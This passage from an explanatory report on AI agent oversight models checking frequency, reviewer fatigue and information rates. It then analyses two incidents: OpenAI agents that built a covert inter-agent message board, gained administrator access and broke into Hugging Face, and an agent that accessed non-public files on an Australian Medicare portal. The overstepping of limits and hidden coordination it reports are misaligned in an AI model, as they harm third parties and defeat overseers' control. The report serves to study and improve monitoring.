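| 100% | 3.2 hours | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 hours | 11.0 | 15.0 |

An overseer whose checks catch half of all faults should check nearly twice as often as one whose checks catch every fault, but the total cost is still much higher. The best checking frequency rises with the square root of a fault's cost, so a fault that costs four times as much justifies checking only twice as often.

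The two-hour response adds 4 to the hourly cost in both rows, whatever the review rate. A team that already checks at the best interval would gain nothing by checking more often, but it would cut the hourly cost by 2 if it responded in one hour instead of two. It might do so by letting the person who sees an alert stop the agent without first finding a manager.

The assumption that checks are independent is probably the least realistic, because someone who misses a subtle fault once is likely to miss it again for the same reason. Suppose that every check catches the obvious half of faults, but only 10% of the subtle half. The average detection rate is 55%, for which the formula gives an exposure of 1.3*T*. The true average is (0.5*T* + 9.5*T*)/2 = 5*T*. If checks happen every two hours, the average exposure is 10 hours instead of 2.6. A different kind of check would help more with subtle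 faults than repeating the same one.

### Reviewers who check less carefully

The formula also treats *p* as fixed. In practice, *p* may fall as checks become more frequent, because reviewers tire, as in Turan's model, or have less time for each check. The next table compares three reviewers who all catch 80% of faults when they check every four hours. The steady reviewer catches 80% at any interval. For the others, *p* is *T*/(*T* + 1) with mild fatigue and *T*²/(*T*² + 4) with steep fatigue. Each cell gives the average exposure before the response, with the detection rate in brackets.

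| Time between checks | Steady reviewer | Mild fatigue | Steep fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 6.0 hours (80%) | 5.0 hours (89%) | 4.5 hours (94%) |
| 4 hours | 3.0 hours (80%) | 3.0 hours (80%) | 3.0 hours (80%) |
| 2 hours | 1.5 hours (80%) | 2.0 hours (67%) | 3.0 hours (50%) |
| 1 hour | 0.8 hours (80%) | 1.5 hours (50%) | 4.5 hours (20%) |
| 30 minutes | 0.4 hours (80%) | 1.3 hours (33%) | 8.3 hours (6%) |
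| Cheapest interval | 2.6 hours | 3.2 hours | 4.2 hours |

Mild fatigue has the same effect as a fixed one-hour delay. With steep fatigue, a reviewer who checks every half hour leaves faults running nearly three times as long as one who checks every two or four hours. Checking twice as often shortens that time only if the detection rate falls by less than half.

This can reverse the advice from the simple formula. If reviewers check every two hours and catch half of all faults, the formula gives an interval of 1.8 hours. But if they catch only half because frequent checks tire them severely, they should check every 4.2 hours. To choose an interval, an employer therefore needs to know both the current detection rate and how it would change with the interval.

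Automated monitors don't tire, so the steady column describes them better, and they can check almost continuously at little cost. However, they tend to miss the same things repeatedly, so the assumption that checks are independent fits them badly.

### Faults that grow

In the model, every hour a fault lasts adds the same amount of harm, but some faults spread. The *data-rate theorem* from control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems such as aircraft and reactors stable, specifies exactly how much information a controller needs when they do. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and separately Girish Nair and Robin Evans, published versions of the theorem in 2004.

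Take a quantity whose distance from its target grows by a factor *a* at each step unless a controller corrects it. The controller learns about it only through a channel that carries *R* bits per step. With *R* bits, a report can distinguish 2^*R* cases, so it can narrow the range of possible values by a factor of 2^*R*. The controller's correction shifts that range without narrowing it further, and by the next step the range has grown by a factor of *a*. Therefore

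new uncertainty = (*a*/2^*R*) × old uncertainty

The uncertainty shrinks only if 2^*R* is greater than *a*, which means *R* must be greater than log₂(*a*). At any lower rate, no controller can keep the quantity within bounds.

Overseeing a deviation that doubles every hour requires more than 1 bit of information an hour, and one that grows eightfold every hour requires more than 3. Reports can come less often if they contain more information. With one report every four hours, a deviation that doubles hourly grows 16-fold between reports, so each report must contain more than 4 bits, while a yes-or-no alarm carries at most 1. A fixed delay doesn't change the minimum rate, but uncertainty keeps growing while the report is in transit. If the deviation doubles hourly, a two-hour delay multiplies the uncertainty by four.

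The comparison with AI oversight suggests that the faster a situation can deteriorate, the more information an overseer needs per hour, and that skill cannot make up for a channel that carries too little. The comparison is limited because nobody has measured a growth factor for an agent's misbehaviour, and a constant one may not exist. The theorem also assumes that the channel reports the relevant quantity and that the controller understands every bit. A trace of several thousand words may contain almost no information about the fault, even though it has far more bits than any alarm.

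The comparison fails most clearly because the controller in the theorem can only correct the system, whereas an overseer can often switch an agent off, so a single correct alarm may be enough if it arrives in time. Keeping a quantity within bounds over the long run is also not enough if one action can do irreversible damage. For most agents, the time until somebody stops them probably matters more than the number of bits per hour the overseer receives.

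### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July intrusion happened during tests of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report and its summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give these dates:

| Date | What the agents did | Who knew, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note for other agents on a shared internal service, the start of an improvised message board | OpenAI does not say that anyone noticed |
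| 26 May | Agents reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended | At around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to the shared service | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June; on-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by the agents made the service unavailable | On 5 July, responders found the compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
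| 8 July | A day after the evaluations resumed, agents regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | OpenAI reports no response until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the intrusion |

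Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. These two failures need different remedies. In June, an alert reached people within about a day, and they correctly traced it to the evaluation. OpenAI took the service offline nine days after the agents gained administrator access, and most of that time came after the alert. More frequent alerts would have helped only if someone had decided differently.

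Information also did not spread within the company. A team had seen the message board in late May, but OpenAI says the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July, about 40 days later. Those leaders fixed the faults they knew about, and OpenAI restarted the evaluations. The detection delay was about two weeks for the first people who saw the board, but much longer for the people who decided whether to restart the evaluations.

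After 8 July, the problem was detection. OpenAI's next alert came 11 days later, and it concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. Meanwhile, the agents were describing their actions in their reasoning. One wrote that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and others refused to take part because they considered the activity unethical. OpenAI had access to this reasoning but did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations.

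OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the agents and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Agents shared working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and broke in on 11 July, so a page that early would have left time to stop the evaluation, and perhaps to have the credentials cancelled.

However, OpenAI tested the system that it deployed after the incident. For its retrospective analysis, it also used hindsight to improve the monitor's detection of the kinds of behaviour involved. The summary gives no false-alarm rate. Davies and Bearman add that such a monitor is an effective safeguard only while the model's reasoning remains monitorable. This is a serious reservation, given that OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

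OpenAI's products include an automatic reviewer that can examine commands that need elevated permissions before they run, then block them or ask the user. In experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary, it ran this reviewer on some of the agents' records and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This kind of check needs no warning time because it holds the command until the reviewer has decided.

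The new rules for responding may matter as much as the monitor. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff could let the run continue because nothing convinced them to stop it, whereas the new rule would require them to pause it unless they were convinced it was safe to continue. This is a sensible default for evaluations, which a developer can pause and restart with little loss. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

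An audit of training records, though a much slower check, could have given earlier warning. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from a training run that contributed to the main model involved, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during training. OpenAI trained its new research models in May and June, so an audit at the time might have raised concerns before the July evaluations began. Audits can therefore inform a developer's next steps, even though they come too late to prevent the actions they examine.

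Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, which are the most informative about how people responded.

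### An Australian Medicare portal

Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites and for its handling of the response.

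The chronology in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gained access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
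| 11 September | Agency staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the portal had a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national security officials knew | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence had therefore existed since June, but nobody had looked for it. The Australian government's systems didn't detect the access either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why.

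OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days before notifying the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Waiting for certainty makes sense when a false warning would do harm, but here it would only have taken up some of the agency's staff time. Meanwhile, the portal still had a flaw that other people might have found. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

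OpenAI sent its warning to Services Australia's mailbox for security tips from the public, which the agency checks once a day. In the checking model, a daily check that never misses an email finds emails after 12 hours on average. This email waited about 35 hours, so either nobody checked the mailbox on the first day or the check missed it. Yet that wait was less than 2% of the 84 days between the access and agency staff learning of it, so checking the mailbox hourly would have barely shortened the total.

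The detection delay again depends on who needed to act. OpenAI could stop its agent and look for similar cases, and it had the information to do so within 54 days at most. Only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it did not find out for 84 days. Measuring the delay only until the developer found out would leave out the last 30 days.

Live monitoring might not have prevented the access. The agent reached the portal between about 4 and 5 in the morning. OpenAI's current rules allow 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 to decide, so if the episode lasted about an hour, a pause might have come just as it ended. A check before each risky command, or a network that blocked the agent's route, could have stopped the access. Live monitoring would mainly have helped by letting Services Australia repair the portal in June rather than September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that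 the agent accessed patient records, so the delay may have done little damage this time.

### Data on detection delay

Both cases come from one company's internal tests, which lacked the safeguards in its products, and they are public because they went badly. They show that long delays happen and that much of a delay can come after somebody has the information, but not how long faults usually last. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so some of the faults it finds could be almost a year old.

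To compare delays across many incidents, developers would need to record five times for each one:

- when the fault started
- when evidence of it first appeared in any channel
- when a person first saw that evidence
- when someone with the authority to act knew what it meant
- when the harm stopped

If most of the delay falls between the second and third times, more frequent checks or a live monitor should help. If it falls between the third and fourth, as with the message board, the company needs better ways to pass on and interpret what its staff have seen. If there is a long gap before the harm stops, the cause is probably slow decisions or too little authority. For incidents that affect outsiders, developers should also record when the affected organisation learned of them.

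Averages based only on real incidents would understate how long faults go undetected, because faults that nobody has found yet are missing from the data. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting harmless faults in agents' work at random times, so that they know when each one started, and randomly assigning the work to hourly, four-hourly or daily checks. For each interval, they would record how often the checks caught a fault, how many false alarms there were and how long the response took. About 40 planted faults per interval would usually be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 50%, though researchers would need more if each reviewer handled several faults.

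If hourly reviewers caught nearly as large a share of faults at each check as daily reviewers did, employers would have good reason to ask for more frequent checks. If the hourly reviewers' detection rate fell as steeply as in the last column of the fatigue table, employers should ask people to check less often and use automated monitors between checks. The researchers should also leave some faults in place after a reviewer has missed them, to see whether the reviewer is any more likely to find them at the next check.
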